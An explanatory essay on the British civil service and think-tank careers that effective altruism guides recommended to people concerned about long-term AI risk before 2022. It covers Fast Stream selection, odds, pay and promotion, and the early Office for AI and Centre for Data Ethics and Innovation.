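# Working on AI policy in Britain: the civil service and think-tank routes recommended to longtermists before 2022

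## What the advice said and how policy advice works in Britain

Between 2017 and 2021, writers in the effective altruism movement advised people worried about the long-term effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to consider careers in British public policy. The movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who see improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, as a key moral priority. Most of the advice came from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that began in Oxford. The recommended employers were the civil service, whose politically neutral officials advise British ministers and carry out their decisions, and, from about 2020, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank on extreme risks originally called Alpenglow.

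The advice predates ChatGPT and Britain's first government body for testing advanced AI models, which launched in 2023 and is now the AI Security Institute. A graduate who followed the advice in 2017 was preparing for a field of policy that had hardly begun.

### Who decides and who advises

Ministers decide policy. They are politicians whom the prime minister picks to run departments such as Health or the Treasury, and nearly all of them are members of one of the two houses of Parliament. Civil servants staff those departments, keep their jobs when the government changes, and have to carry out decisions even when they think them mistaken.

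Usually an official writes a short paper, called a submission, that sets out the problem, some options and a recommendation. The minister's private office, a small team of officials who organise the minister's day and correspondence, passes it to the minister, who decides. If the decision costs money, the Treasury has to agree, and if it affects other departments' work, they have to agree too. If existing law gives the government no power to act, ministers need Parliament to pass a bill. Officials, an agency or a regulator then carry out the decision.

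The career advice rests on the room this leaves officials to shape policy. 80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs*, the charity's review of the British civil service, opens with a story from 1997. Tony Blair made Alan Milburn a health minister and told him that there was no health policy and that his job was to get one. Milburn met Graham Winyard, the Deputy Chief Medical Officer, and by Winyard's account that meeting led to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the body that judges which treatments are worth the health service's money. The story calls for some caution because its source is the official whose influence it illustrates. It also took place just after Labour returned to power following eighteen years in opposition, a time when British policy was about as open to change as it ever gets.

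There is better evidence that ministers leave much to officials. The review quotes R. A. W. Rhodes, a professor of government who studied the daily lives of ministers and concluded that making policy is not their main activity; mostly they are the government's public face. It also cites a study by Edward Page and Bill Jenkins of officials who work on policy, in which only 31% of respondents had done similar work in the same area before. That figure was encouraging for newcomers hoping to work on AI policy, since British departments do not expect specialists. It also means that an official who has mastered a subject may soon be working on another.

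Special advisers are exempt from the rule of neutrality and may give party-political advice. Ministers appoint them personally, and their jobs end when the minister's does. There were roughly a hundred across government in these years, and a single adviser could have a lot of influence. Dominic Cummings, who became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in 2019, had mentioned the risk from misaligned AI on his blog. In January 2020 he advertised for data scientists and unconventional people to join him in Number 10, the prime minister's office, but he left before the end of the year.

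Parliament passes laws and questions ministers, but the government introduces most of the bills that succeed. Drawing on Anthony King's book *Who Governs Britain?*, 80,000 Hours added that select committees, the groups of MPs who examine each department's work, tend to have little influence over the departments. MPs also employ researchers and assistants. *Working in Parliament*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, estimated that about 200 people apply for each post. It recommended the work for the early years of a career but considered it unlikely to be the best choice for a whole one. All-party parliamentary groups are informal clubs of MPs and peers interested in a particular subject. They have no formal powers, and outsiders often organise them. Zhang (2021), in *Becoming a Member of Parliament*, described running one as part of a job as a charity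 lobbyist.

Think tanks are outside government and publish research and brief officials and politicians, but they do not make policy decisions. Oxford University Careers Service's *National Policy and Government* (2025) describes them as more concerned with policy than with politics, though some lean towards a party's position.

Sam Hilton has described trying to influence policy from outside government. After leaving the civil service, he coordinated the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which promotes the interests of people not yet born. In March 2021 the National Security Adviser wrote to thank him for his contribution to the Integrated Review, the government's new statement of security and foreign policy. The review publicly committed the government to re-examining how it assesses risk, including risks that set off or compound one another. Hilton had spent months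 arguing for this, in a policy paper and in dealings with politicians and officials, but he said it was hard to know how much his input had changed. Outside advisers are usually in this position, which is a reason to treat any think tank's list of its successes with some care.

### Why work on AI policy before there was anything to enforce

The fullest early statement of the case came from Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. His *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017) distinguished short-term from long-term AI policy. Short-term policy covered issues already in the news, such as liability for driverless cars, biased algorithms and automated surveillance. Long-term policy covered problems that would arise only, or mostly, once AI was far more advanced, such as the loss of human control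 over very capable systems or a destabilising race between states to build them. Brundage admitted that the distinction was not very firm, since nobody knew how fast the technology would advance and a "long-term" problem might arise early.

He gave three reasons for starting before the need was obvious. Solutions could take a long time to put in place. Some questions were easier to settle while AI was weak and few groups had a stake in the answers. Nobody knew when major advances would come, so a sudden one was possible. He also estimated that less than 10% of all work on AI policy concerned highly capable future systems. If the problem was very large and few people worked on it, one more person would make more difference there than in a crowded field. He gave no count to support the 10% figure, which is best read as a guess by somebody who knew most of the people involved.

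In 2017, Brundage saw little for people in government offices to do about long-term AI policy for the time being. Good proposals were scarce, so he rated research above advocacy, and he expected it to be years before putting such policy into practice became especially critical. He also thought that telling governments AI would give them a strategic advantage might speed up the AI race, and that sensational or low-quality analysis might discredit the subject.

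The argument for joining a government early was that the recruit would build career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that make later, more influential jobs easier to get, and would already be in place when decisions about advanced AI came up. The plan could fail if the recruit left, was working on something else when those decisions came up, or held a post in which any competent person would have done the same.

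D_M_x (2020), a serving British civil servant, shared that last worry. In *How high impact are UK policy career paths?*, D_M_x asked where the counterfactual impact came from, meaning the difference a person makes compared with whoever would otherwise have held the job. On global poverty, D_M_x did not expect a member of the movement to know better than the officials already in the aid department. AI looked different, because a recruit worried about it would probably hold unusual beliefs about how soon advanced systems might arrive, though D_M_x noted that such beliefs help only if they turn out to be true. The disagreement seems to be about those beliefs, because the longtermist case for a British AI policy job rested less on talent than on the claim to have foreseen something that other officials had not.

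### What the guides said about Britain

Brundage's guide, which 80,000 Hours published on 7 June 2017, covered British routes in one sentence. It said that experience in party politics, for example as an assistant to an MP, or in the civil service, for example in the business department or on the Fast Stream (its accelerated graduate scheme), "might be helpful". The guide presented Britain mainly as a place for long-term research, at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge and the London company DeepMind, while its examples of government bodies were overwhelmingly American.

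Brundage relied on his own knowledge of the field, help from the charity's staff and comments from seventeen people he thanked by name, including AI researchers, other AI governance specialists and 80,000 Hours staff. He cited no conversation with a British official, which is perhaps why he claimed so little. The charity has since edited the guide, and its reading list now contains an item from 2022, but its sentence on Britain still names a business department that the government broke up in 2023.

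The civil service review, *Policy-oriented government jobs* (Batty, 2017), followed on 5 October 2017 and is much more substantial on Britain. It drew on eight serving civil servants, three in the Treasury and five on the Fast Stream (two generalists, an economist, a statistician and a digital specialist). It also drew on a senior political adviser, an experienced civil servant who had moved to a think tank, and Owen Barder, a development economist and former official. Its written sources were four books on British government, the Fast Stream website, and material from bodies such as the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works.

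This is a respectable basis for a career guide, but a skewed one. Most of the serving officials were near the start of their careers and the others came from one unusually powerful department, so the review was better placed to describe how to get in than what a senior official in a technical field can achieve. 80,000 Hours does not identify any of the eleven as working on AI. It called the review a "medium-depth investigation" and its list of the best places to work "initial guesses".

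Batty recommended Number 10, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, which direct or finance the rest of government, to people working on almost any large problem, and the national security and defence bodies to those working on catastrophic risks. For AI in particular he added only two places. The Government Office for Science, with about 80 staff, had written a report on AI and supported a council that advised the prime minister on science and technology. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had written the national digital strategy, which included plans to support the AI industry, and one of his interviewees expected much of future AI policy to happen there.

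Batty's 2017 review does not list two bodies that later readers would look for: the Office for AI, a joint government unit set up to carry out Britain's industrial policy on AI, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body on the ethics and governance of data and AI. Neither had been announced when the review came out. The government announced CDEI in its budget of 22 November 2017 and the Office for AI in an industrial strategy published five days later, about seven weeks after the review.

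80,000 Hours updated its civil service review in 2022 to say that the Fast Stream had paused its intake for 2023, but it did not change the list of workplaces. The review still recommended the Department for International Development, which had ceased to exist in 2020, and still omitted the government's two AI units. A British reader who relied on the review between 2018 and 2022 would not have learned that these units existed. 80,000 Hours' archive has no other career review under the heading "Civil Service" until October 2021, although the charity had published a full article on working in American AI policy in January 2019.

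Informal advice filled the gap. On 28 September 2019 weeatquince posted notes on British policy and politics careers to the Effective Altruism Forum. This is the handle of Sam Hilton, who also used it to post *Managing risk in the EA policy space* (2019) that December. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's profile, *Sam Hilton*, he had spent five years as a civil service policy adviser, leading the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy and working on financial stability at the Treasury. He had also founded Effective Altruism London, so he had an interest in seeing others take the route he described.

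Hilton presented the notes as answers from recent conversations rather than a comprehensive guide. He sorted the jobs into party politics, the civil service, and policy work outside government, and leaned towards politics as the route with the most impact, though perhaps the hardest to do really well in. In the comments he estimated that maybe 40 members of the movement were then in the civil service and none in politics. For advice on entering the civil service, he referred readers to the 2017 review, which he thought better than his own notes. He added an account of the Office for AI and CDEI from someone who knew how such units worked, and observed that the official risk assessments he had seen did not recognise risks from AI.

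The last of the guides, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (Todd, 2021), is an 80,000 Hours profile of AI policy careers that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, posted to the Forum on 9 November 2021. Todd wrote that the field should aim to spread the benefits of powerful AI broadly, avoid making military competition worse, and get the groups that build AI to cooperate on safety. He estimated that there were perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical safety researchers and "only a handful" of people working on strategy or policy with a long-term view. Research posts were scarce, he wrote, but policy positions "could absorb hundreds of people".

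Of the eleven organisations Todd recommended, only CLTR had the purpose of influencing British policy. It gives policymakers access to academic experts and turns research into recommendations suited to Britain. The other organisations based in Britain were two Oxford research institutes and DeepMind. The government entries were the US Congress, the White House science office, the office of the US defence secretary and a fellowship that places scientists in American federal agencies, and no British department appeared. For people outside the United States, Todd wrote that similar government roles elsewhere "can also be useful".

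Todd kept the charity's "medium-depth" label but named no interviewees, so it is impossible to tell whether Whitehall was left out because of a judgement about British departments or because nobody had looked at them recently. The advice also came from a small circle. Batty and Todd had both commented on Brundage's draft, and Hilton has said that the 2017 review took account of his views before his own notes referred readers to it. Their shared opinion that a British policy career was worth considering therefore carries less weight than four separate investigations would have.

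## Getting into the civil service: the Fast Stream and other ways in

Recruits who wanted to influence decisions about advanced AI had to be reasonably senior by the time those decisions came up, so their starting grade and speed of promotion both mattered. The grades relevant to graduates, from lowest to highest, are executive officer (EO), higher executive officer (HEO), senior executive officer (SEO), Grade 7, Grade 6 and the senior civil service. When 80,000 Hours reviewed the civil service in 2017, only about 5,100 of its 419,400 officials, or roughly one in eighty, were in the senior civil service.

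The charity described three ways into the civil service. The Fast Stream recruited graduates for the whole of government and moved them through several postings. A few departments, notably the Treasury, ran their own graduate schemes. Eligible people could also apply for specific posts on the Civil Service Jobs website.

The recommended route depended on experience. For people with less than four years of work experience, the advice was usually to try for a graduate scheme. They were also advised to apply for EO posts, as a backup and to have a job during an application process that could take up to a year. People with about four years' experience were advised to apply directly for SEO posts, and those with more, or with especially relevant experience, might get a Grade 7 post. Fast streamers start at HEO level, so a scheme would be a step down for someone already qualified for an SEO post.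 Oxford University Careers Service's *Government and Public Services* similarly states that new graduates who apply directly usually enter as EOs or HEOs, and that some people with doctorates or substantial work experience can reach SEO.

Applying directly is difficult because most vacancies are open only to existing officials, according to Kirsten, a civil servant who answered questions about applications on the Effective Altruism Forum. Once recruits have passed probation, normally after six months, they can apply for any internally advertised post. Kirsten therefore thought an administrative job was a reasonable way in for people with mainly administrative experience, and suggested that applicants consider starting outside their preferred policy area and moving later.

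### Choosing a graduate scheme

80,000 Hours favoured schemes that prepared recruits for policy work, gave them a range of experience and placed them in departments that were powerful or worked on pressing problems. It advised against the scheme in the Houses of Parliament, which it thought less influential than the departments. It also advised against supporting roles such as IT and finance, because people in them cannot choose to work on a particular problem. It was wary of the analytical schemes in economics, statistics, operational research and social research, because it seemed to it that policy generalists often decide the main parts of a policy while specialists supply particular analyses.

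The charity judged three schemes best and did not rank them. The Treasury's scheme was attractive because the department is powerful and even its junior officials can influence large budgets, but it offered narrower experience than the Fast Stream. The generalist Fast Stream offered the widest experience but also the greatest risk of dull postings. The diplomatic Fast Stream led to the Foreign Office, a prestigious department that worked on problems such as nuclear proliferation, although two interviewees said it had lost influence.

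The charity gave different advice to graduates with certain degrees. It thought the Treasury was probably the best choice for those whose degree was at least half economics, because Treasury economists work inside policy teams. It suggested the science and engineering Fast Stream to anyone with a master's or doctorate in natural science, mathematics or engineering, since science policy matters for managing risks from technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens.

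That suggestion is in tension with the warning about specialists. 80,000 Hours acknowledged the problem and named two likely ways it could be wrong. The generalist scheme might have too many bad postings to be worth the risk, and the science and engineering scheme might disappoint if policy generalists, rather than science specialists, made the most important science policy.

Later evidence supports the worry about postings. The Institute for Government's *Tackling the challenges faced by the fast stream* drew on four focus groups and a survey of 587 people in February and March 2025, made up of 237 on the scheme, 237 who had left it and 113 who had applied or were thinking of applying. Fast streamers complained of undemanding work and very little responsibility, and one called the matching of people to postings "such a Russian roulette". The Institute blamed the growth of the scheme, and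 departments that had used fast streamers to fill gaps during recruitment freezes. Respondents chose to take part, so the survey cannot show what proportion of postings are bad, but 80,000 Hours had heard similar complaints eight years earlier.

A bad posting also came to matter more. Under the design that began in 2013, generalists did four six-month postings and then two of a year. The cohort that joined in autumn 2018 had a three-year scheme with 12-month postings, according to the Civil Service's annual report for 2017 and 2018. The change was meant to give recruits more depth, and it probably did, but one poor posting now took up a third of the scheme.

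It is harder to check whether science specialists get to shape policy, because recruitment figures do not show who wrote a policy. The notice for the latest round, Government Science and Engineering's *Applications are now open for Science and Engineering Fast Stream 2026* (2025), lists critical emerging technologies among the areas recruits work on, alongside climate, energy and health. A scientist on the scheme could therefore work close to AI policy, but 80,000 Hours left open whether they would decide it or advise the person who does.

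### The case for applying directly

Some people who knew the civil service doubted that the Fast Stream deserved its reputation. Sam Hilton told a reader on the Forum that even a year or two of experience might be enough to get an SEO post or better, and that this might be better than joining the scheme. A commenter on Kirsten's post was not convinced that the scheme was much better than getting any civil service job and moving around independently. Neither gave figures, and there may not be any, because a fair comparison would have to follow similar people through each route.

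The disagreement is partly about speed. Fast streamers typically take about three years to rise from HEO to Grade 7, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service fast stream*. Quick promotion is the scheme's main selling point, but some fast streamers have struggled to find a Grade 7 post when they finish.

For somebody worried about AI, control over the subject of their work matters at least as much. Civil Service Careers' *Starting on the Fast Stream* says applicants cannot choose their department or role. The 2018 generalists had a little more say, since the Civil Service matched more than 800 of them to one of their three preferred areas of career interest, or "clusters". Fast streamers could also once name the departments they preferred. The Institute for Government's *The size, shape and development of the fast stream* explains that since 2025 they have been able to specify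 only the skills they want to develop. A recruit could now complete the whole scheme without working on AI, whereas someone who applies directly for a post knows what the job is.

Candidates who narrowly failed the Fast Stream's final assessment could still get an ordinary post through the Direct Appointment Scheme, which the 2017 review did not mention. The Civil Service offered 488 such posts for 2017 and 1,126 for 2018. Of the 2018 posts, 539 were at HEO, the grade at which fast streamers start. These posts lacked the Fast Stream's accelerated promotion, but they also didn't require its compulsory moves.

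Many fast streamers seem to decide after joining that another civil service post would suit them better. Of the 237 former fast streamers who answered the Institute for Government's survey, 85, or 36%, had left early for another civil service post. One said they had left after two months for a permanent job as a Senior Executive Officer. The Institute treats this as a failure of retention, and for the scheme it is, but it might be a good outcome for a longtermist who moved to the post they had joined to get.

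On this evidence, 80,000 Hours was right to recommend the Fast Stream to new graduates, as long as they also applied for ordinary posts. Its four-year threshold looks too high for someone with two or three years of relevant experience who already knew AI was the subject they cared about.

### Selection in 2017

Fast Stream candidates went through the same basic stages whichever scheme they wanted. They began with two untimed online questionnaires, one asking how they would respond to situations at work and the other asking about their own behaviour. The civil service had recently dropped its online verbal and numerical reasoning tests to attract a more diverse intake.

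Those who passed took an 80-minute "e-tray" exercise, which simulates an official's inbox, and then a 20-minute video interview. Some schemes added an application form or a numerical test. The last stage common to all schemes was a half-day assessment centre, in London or Newcastle, with a leadership, an analysis and a group exercise. Some schemes then held their own further selection. The Treasury's process was similar but kept numerical and verbal reasoning tests and included an interview at the assessment centre.

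80,000 Hours advised candidates to study the civil service's competency framework, the list of behaviours recruiters looked for, and to ask someone who had been through the assessment centre to share their written feedback. It reported that one interviewee thought it was worth trying up to three times.

The Summer Diversity Internship Programme was open to undergraduates who were disabled, from an ethnic minority or from a poorer background. Interns who performed satisfactorily received a "Fast Pass" straight to the Fast Stream assessment centre. In 2018 the Civil Service took 446 interns from about 3,040 applicants, or roughly one in seven, a far higher acceptance rate than the Fast Stream's. The internship opened to all undergraduates in 2023, but in 2025 the government announced that it would restrict the programme to those from lower socio-economic backgrounds.

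### Success Profiles and how to answer a "behaviour" question

Since 2019 the civil service has recruited using Success Profiles instead of relying on the competency framework. Recruiters can assess Behaviours, Strengths, Abilities, Experience and Technical Skills. Each of the nine Behaviours is described at six levels, and the Fast Stream uses Level 3, which covers Higher Executive Officer (HEO) and Senior Executive Officer (SEO). Oxford University Careers Service advises candidates to concentrate on the official examples for the grade they want.

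Most adverts name a few Behaviours and ask for evidence of each, often in 250 words. One may be the lead Behaviour, and recruiters do not score the others if the applicant fails it. Kirsten used "Communicating and Influencing" as an example and suggested a story about recruiting members for a student group.

Suppose the group signed up 30 people last year, nearly all from one department. A weak applicant would write that they enjoy working with people and handled the publicity. A better one would give the background in a sentence and spend most of the 250 words on what they did and why. They might explain that the old leaflet assumed readers had heard of the group, so they rewrote it for newcomers, and that they persuaded lecturers in three other departments to let them speak for two minutes before class. They would finish by saying that 60 people joined, twice as many as the year before.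 Kirsten advised giving one example for each Behaviour, going into depth, and always including an objective result.

The applicant can use the same story at interview and can bring notes. The story should take about five minutes, including follow-up questions. An applicant who is asked whether they used digital methods, and did not, can describe another occasion or say what they would do differently next time. Kirsten noted that people often score higher after follow-up questions than they would have without them. Strengths questions are simpler and test enthusiasm. An applicant who likes being organised but has little experience of it might score three out of four, and one who can add a real example might score four.

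Applicants get little credit in any of this for knowing about AI. Kirsten had never seen a post that required a master's degree, and recruiters do not consider which university awarded one. Subject knowledge counts when the advert asks for Experience or Technical Skills, which is more common for senior and specialist posts. Longtermists would usually have to get in on the strength of something other than their ideas about AI, such as their work in the student group.

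### The odds

A candidate's chance of success was small, though the 2017 review gave no figure for it. Figures for 2017 and 2018 come from a ministerial answer in the House of Lords, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, and cover only external applicants. Figures for later years come from government tables and include serving officials: *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2022* (2024), *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2023* (2024), *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2024* (2024) and *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025). "Successful" means that assessors recommended the candidate for appointment, though some candidates then turn the job down.

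| Year of entry | Applicants | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 40,570 | 1,233 | 3.0% |
| 2018 | 40,457 | 1,411 | 3.5% |
| 2022 | 38,950 | 1,093 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | 26,899 | 1,084 | 4.0% |
| 2024 | 44,362 | 986 | 2.2% |
| 2025 | 72,691 | 754 | 1.0% |

The Fast Stream became more competitive between 2018 and 2022. Applications reached 64,697 in 2020, when the pandemic had unsettled the graduate job market. By 2021 the success rate had fallen to 1.8%, which the Institute for Government describes as the lowest since 1998, and the 2025 rate was lower still.

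These averages include many people who gave the application little thought, so a serious candidate's chances were better. The Institute found that 7.2% of Oxford and Cambridge graduates who applied in 2024 succeeded, against 1.1% of those from outside the Russell Group of research universities. Many readers of a charity that began in Oxford would have been Oxford or Cambridge graduates, but more than nine in ten applicants from those universities still failed. At the 2017 rate, an average candidate who applied three times had only about a 9% chance of at least one success, if each attempt is treated as independent.

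Acceptance rates varied widely among the schemes that 80,000 Hours recommended. In 2022 the diplomatic scheme accepted 44 of the 10,814 people who had put it first, or 0.4%, while the generalist scheme accepted 4.9%. The science and engineering scheme accepted 9.8% in 2023 but only 1.2% in 2025, or 38 of 3,046 people, according to the Cabinet Office's *Fast Stream Annual Report 2025* (2025). A science degree gave no special advantage across the Fast Stream as a whole. In 2018, 272 of the 7,620 applicants with a science or engineering background succeeded, about the same rate as everyone else.

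Candidates could hold several preferences at once, so naming the diplomatic scheme cost them little. Counting on it would have been a mistake.

### How long promotion takes

Batty's review for the charity appeared three weeks before applications closed for the 2018 Fast Stream. A reader who applied immediately and was accepted would have started in autumn 2018. 80,000 Hours estimated that going from a graduate scheme to Grade 7 took about four years, and reaching the lowest level of the senior civil service took about 15. The pay figures below are the medians it published in 2017.

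| Grade | Median pay in 2017 | Time from joining a graduate scheme | A 2018 entrant arrives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEO and SEO | £33,810 | Immediate | 2018 |
| Grades 7 and 6 | £54,460 | About 4 years to Grade 7 | About 2022 |
| Senior civil service | £81,500 | About 15 years | About 2033 |

The shorter scheme for the 2018 cohort could have let a recruit reach Grade 7 sooner, in 2021. Either way, the recruit would have had a middle-ranking post when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and when the AI Security Institute was set up afterwards. In October 2026 they would still be about seven years from the senior civil service.

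These are estimates for somebody who does well, and the charity gave no separate source for the promotion times. The 15-year figure deserves the most caution. The Institute for Government reported that many people now see the Fast Stream as a route only to Grades 7 and 6, with little expectation that its graduates will go higher. Senior posts were also scarce. In 2017, only 5,100 of the roughly 145,000 officials at HEO or above were in the senior civil service.

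The value of joining early therefore depended on when the important decisions would come. A 2018 graduate might be running a directorate by the late 2030s, but in the early 2020s would still be drafting advice for somebody else. Mid-career entrants were better placed if the decisions came early. If the charity's figures are right, it takes about 11 years to get from Grade 7 to the senior civil service, so somebody who joined at Grade 7 in 2018 could expect to get there in about 2029.

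### Pay

Starting salaries on the graduate schemes in 2017 were between £25,000 and £32,000, and most were £28,000. 80,000 Hours thought these were comparable with salaries on many private graduate schemes but well below those in finance, consulting and law. The gap widened with seniority, and the most senior officials earned less than half as much as their private-sector equivalents.

First-year fast streamers earn £31,554 in 2025–26 and those in their fourth year earn £40,098, according to the Institute for Government. The first-year salary is about 13% higher than the usual starting salary in 2017, but consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since then, so starting pay is considerably lower in real terms than when the charity recommended the job.

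Fast streamers also earn less than other officials at the same grade. In 2023 members of their union, the FDA, voted to strike for the first time. They did not walk out, and negotiations produced a 6.75% pay rise over two years and the scheme's first London allowance. The FDA has since linked the number of people who leave early to dissatisfaction with pay. It has an interest in saying so because it negotiates their pay, but fast streamers told the Institute for Government's researchers much the same.

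### Nationality and visas

In 2017, graduates needed at least a lower second-class degree to join the Fast Stream, and some schemes required more. The science and engineering scheme now requires a postgraduate degree in the field or chartered status. Existing civil servants are exempt from the degree requirement on most schemes.

Nationality was a stricter limit. Under the rules of June 2016, which 80,000 Hours cited, the civil service was generally open to nationals of Britain, Ireland, the Commonwealth, the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Turkey, and to some family members. An American without one of these nationalities could not normally apply. The diplomatic scheme accepted only British citizens.

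Free movement from the European Union ended on 31 December 2020, so an EU passport no longer brings an automatic right to work in Britain, and Kirsten said the civil service does not generally sponsor work visas. Kirsten, who was not a lawyer, thought a student with a provisional offer of an SEO post would probably be unable to take it full time on a student visa, but told the student to check the rules. Applicants living abroad can apply, but may find it harder to get security clearance.

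Some posts in national security and international relations require British citizenship. 80,000 Hours recommended several bodies in those fields for work on catastrophic risks, so a Canadian or Indian citizen might be able to join the civil service but be ineligible for the jobs that drew them to it.

### The pause that did not happen, and the scheme in 2026

Boris Johnson's government decided on the pause in Fast Stream recruitment that 80,000 Hours noted in its review, and Rishi Sunak's government reversed the decision. Recruitment resumed with a much shorter application period, and 1,084 applicants were successful for 2023.

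The note is still in the review. Anybody who relied on it and did not apply missed unusually good odds, because the confusion had helped reduce applications to 26,899, 58% below the 2020 peak. The overall success rate was 4.0%, but it was 6.4% for the generalist scheme and 9.8% for the science and engineering scheme. The Institute for Government suspects the episode damaged candidates' trust for longer than the pause would have lasted.

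Applications have since recovered, but the number of places has not. The scheme accepted 754 candidates for 2025, the fewest in more than a decade, and the Institute for Government wants it to shrink further so that it can concentrate on training future senior officials. In 2024 the government split the generalist scheme into two, Government Policy and Operational Delivery. Government Policy is the natural choice for somebody interested in AI regulation. In 2025 it took 217 of the 10,315 people who made it their first choice, or about 2%.

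Selection for the 2026 intake was shorter than in 2017. Candidates took two online tests and then attended a half-day online assessment centre, where they wrote a piece of advice, did a stakeholder communication exercise and discussed their development. Most schemes then held a final selection board, but the Government Policy scheme did not. Successful candidates were due to start on 7 or 28 September 2026.

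### Expert secondments

People who already have expertise in AI can now also enter government through fellowships that did not exist when 80,000 Hours was writing in 2017. The No10 Innovation Fellowship brings in outside specialists in data and digital technology. The DSIT Fellowship brings experts into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was created in 2023 and is responsible for AI policy. Fellows serve for a limited period and do not have to work their way up from HEO.

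A fellowship lets an established researcher try the civil service with less commitment than a change of career. It also avoids the problem with Behaviour questions, since fellows are hired for their expertise. The drawback is that fellowships are temporary, so fellows may miss important decisions made after they leave unless they find a permanent post before the fellowship ends.

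## Choosing a team: the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the central departments

People who joined the civil service in 2019 to work on AI could consider two new units, the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), as well as the older central departments. The notes that Sam Hilton posted to the Forum that September included a short account of how to choose. Its author thought CDEI was better for people worried about AI risk and regulation, because its work was closer to both. People with no experience of AI would probably do better at the Office for AI, where they had more chance of building relevant career capital. The Treasury, the Cabinet Office and Number 10 might be better still for career capital.

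The author was tentative about this. The business department's team was already full, and the units seemed likely to recruit generally rather than for specific posts, so applicants could not know what work they would get. Parts of the account also describe the units as still being planned. The author was probably judging them by their announced purposes, because they had done little yet.

### Two units from one industrial policy

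Both units came out of an effort to help the AI industry grow. In October 2017 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, published an independent review of the industry for the government. The AI Sector Deal followed in April 2018, with about £1 billion of committed investment. It was part of the UK government's Industrial Strategy, which had made AI and data one of its "Grand Challenges". Three public bodies came with the deal: the Office for AI, CDEI and the AI Council, a committee of outside experts.

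Most of the table's facts about CDEI come from the government's response to a public consultation, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2018), and from CDEI's two-year review (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). The description of CDEI's later remit comes from the Office for Artificial Intelligence's web page about its own responsibilities.

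| | Office for AI | CDEI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2017, in the Industrial Strategy | November 2017, in the Budget |
| Started | Head appointed May 2018 | Chair from July 2018, full board from November 2018 |
| Parent | Business and digital departments, jointly | Digital department |
| Remit | Carry out the Sector Deal and later the National AI Strategy | Advise ministers on how to govern data and AI |
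| Legal powers | None | None |
| Staff | At least ten in about 2021 | 3 in 2018, 46 in 2021 |
| Budget | Part of its parents' budgets | £2.5 million in 2019–20, £4.5 million in 2021–22 |
| Main outputs | National AI Strategy | Reviews of online targeting and of algorithmic bias, "AI barometer" |
| End of the name | 2024 | 2024 |

The staff figure for the Office for AI is a minimum, taken from a brochure on British AI in which the Office thanked its team by name. The £1 billion was investment in the whole sector, so it doesn't show how much the Office itself could spend.

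### What CDEI could do

Ministers consulted on CDEI for twelve weeks in 2018 and received more than 100 responses, including from Google, DeepMind and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute in Cambridge. Ministers proposed that CDEI should look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, agree good practice and advise the government. Respondents generally agreed that it should not be a regulator. Some businesses thought the plans gave too much weight to ethics and too little to innovation, while some charities and academics doubted that a body with close links to industry could challenge unethical practice.

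The government promised to give CDEI a basis in law after a trial period, which it thought was the best way to secure CDEI's long-term credibility and accountability. Until then, CDEI was a committee of the digital department. People who joined its staff were ordinary civil servants in that department, and any independence belonged to the board. The chair had to agree each year's programme with the Secretary of State, and in return ministers promised to respond to CDEI's substantive recommendations within six months and lay its annual report before Parliament.

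CDEI's growth made it attractive to people looking for a first job in AI policy. It went from 3 staff to 46 in three years, while the Office for AI stayed small.

The claim that CDEI was closer to AI risk has held up less well. In the *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019), its board said it would focus on "immediate issues" and on AI already in use or soon to be. The board's nine questions for choosing subjects covered an issue's likely impact, including long-term risks, but also whether it needed immediate action, how worried the public was, and whether the work suited the government's priorities. A problem that might arise in twenty years would have done badly on most of these.

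CDEI's first two reviews, which it agreed with the government, covered online targeting of content and advertising, and bias in algorithms. Its AI barometer of June 2020 covered the opportunities and risks of AI in five sectors. All of this was what Brundage had called short-term AI policy. CDEI came closest to longtermist concerns when it helped the Ministry of Defence write ethical principles for its use of AI, and when it ran a programme on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that a system is trustworthy and complies with the law. Officials who worked on assurance would have learned something useful about testing AI. There is no sign that anybody at CDEI had the job of thinking about loss of control over advanced systems.

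The account in Hilton's notes also suggested that CDEI might one day become a regulator, but had not yet done so because nobody knew what regulation was needed. By 2021, however, CDEI itself was arguing that the government should help existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors instead of creating a single new one.

### One review, from commission to reply

CDEI's review of algorithmic bias shows what its advisory role involved. The Chancellor commissioned the review in the October 2018 Budget, and CDEI planned to finish it by March 2020. The pandemic delayed the work, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) came out on 27 November. CDEI staff studied recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. They called for evidence, interviewed companies, commissioned polls and paid Faculty, an AI company, to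 work on techniques for reducing bias.

The review made 17 recommendations to the government and regulators. The most demanding, Recommendation 16, was that the government should require all public bodies to publish information about any algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals, including how they decided to use it and what they did to ensure fair treatment.

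The timing was very good for an adviser. In August 2020 the government had abandoned the algorithm it was using to award school grades after the pandemic stopped exams, and bias in algorithms had become front-page news.

The six-month deadline for a reply passed in late May 2021. Oliver Dowden, the Secretary of State, replied on 1 July in the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021). Taylor's term as CDEI's chair ended that month. The letter also answered CDEI's review of online targeting, published 17 months earlier.

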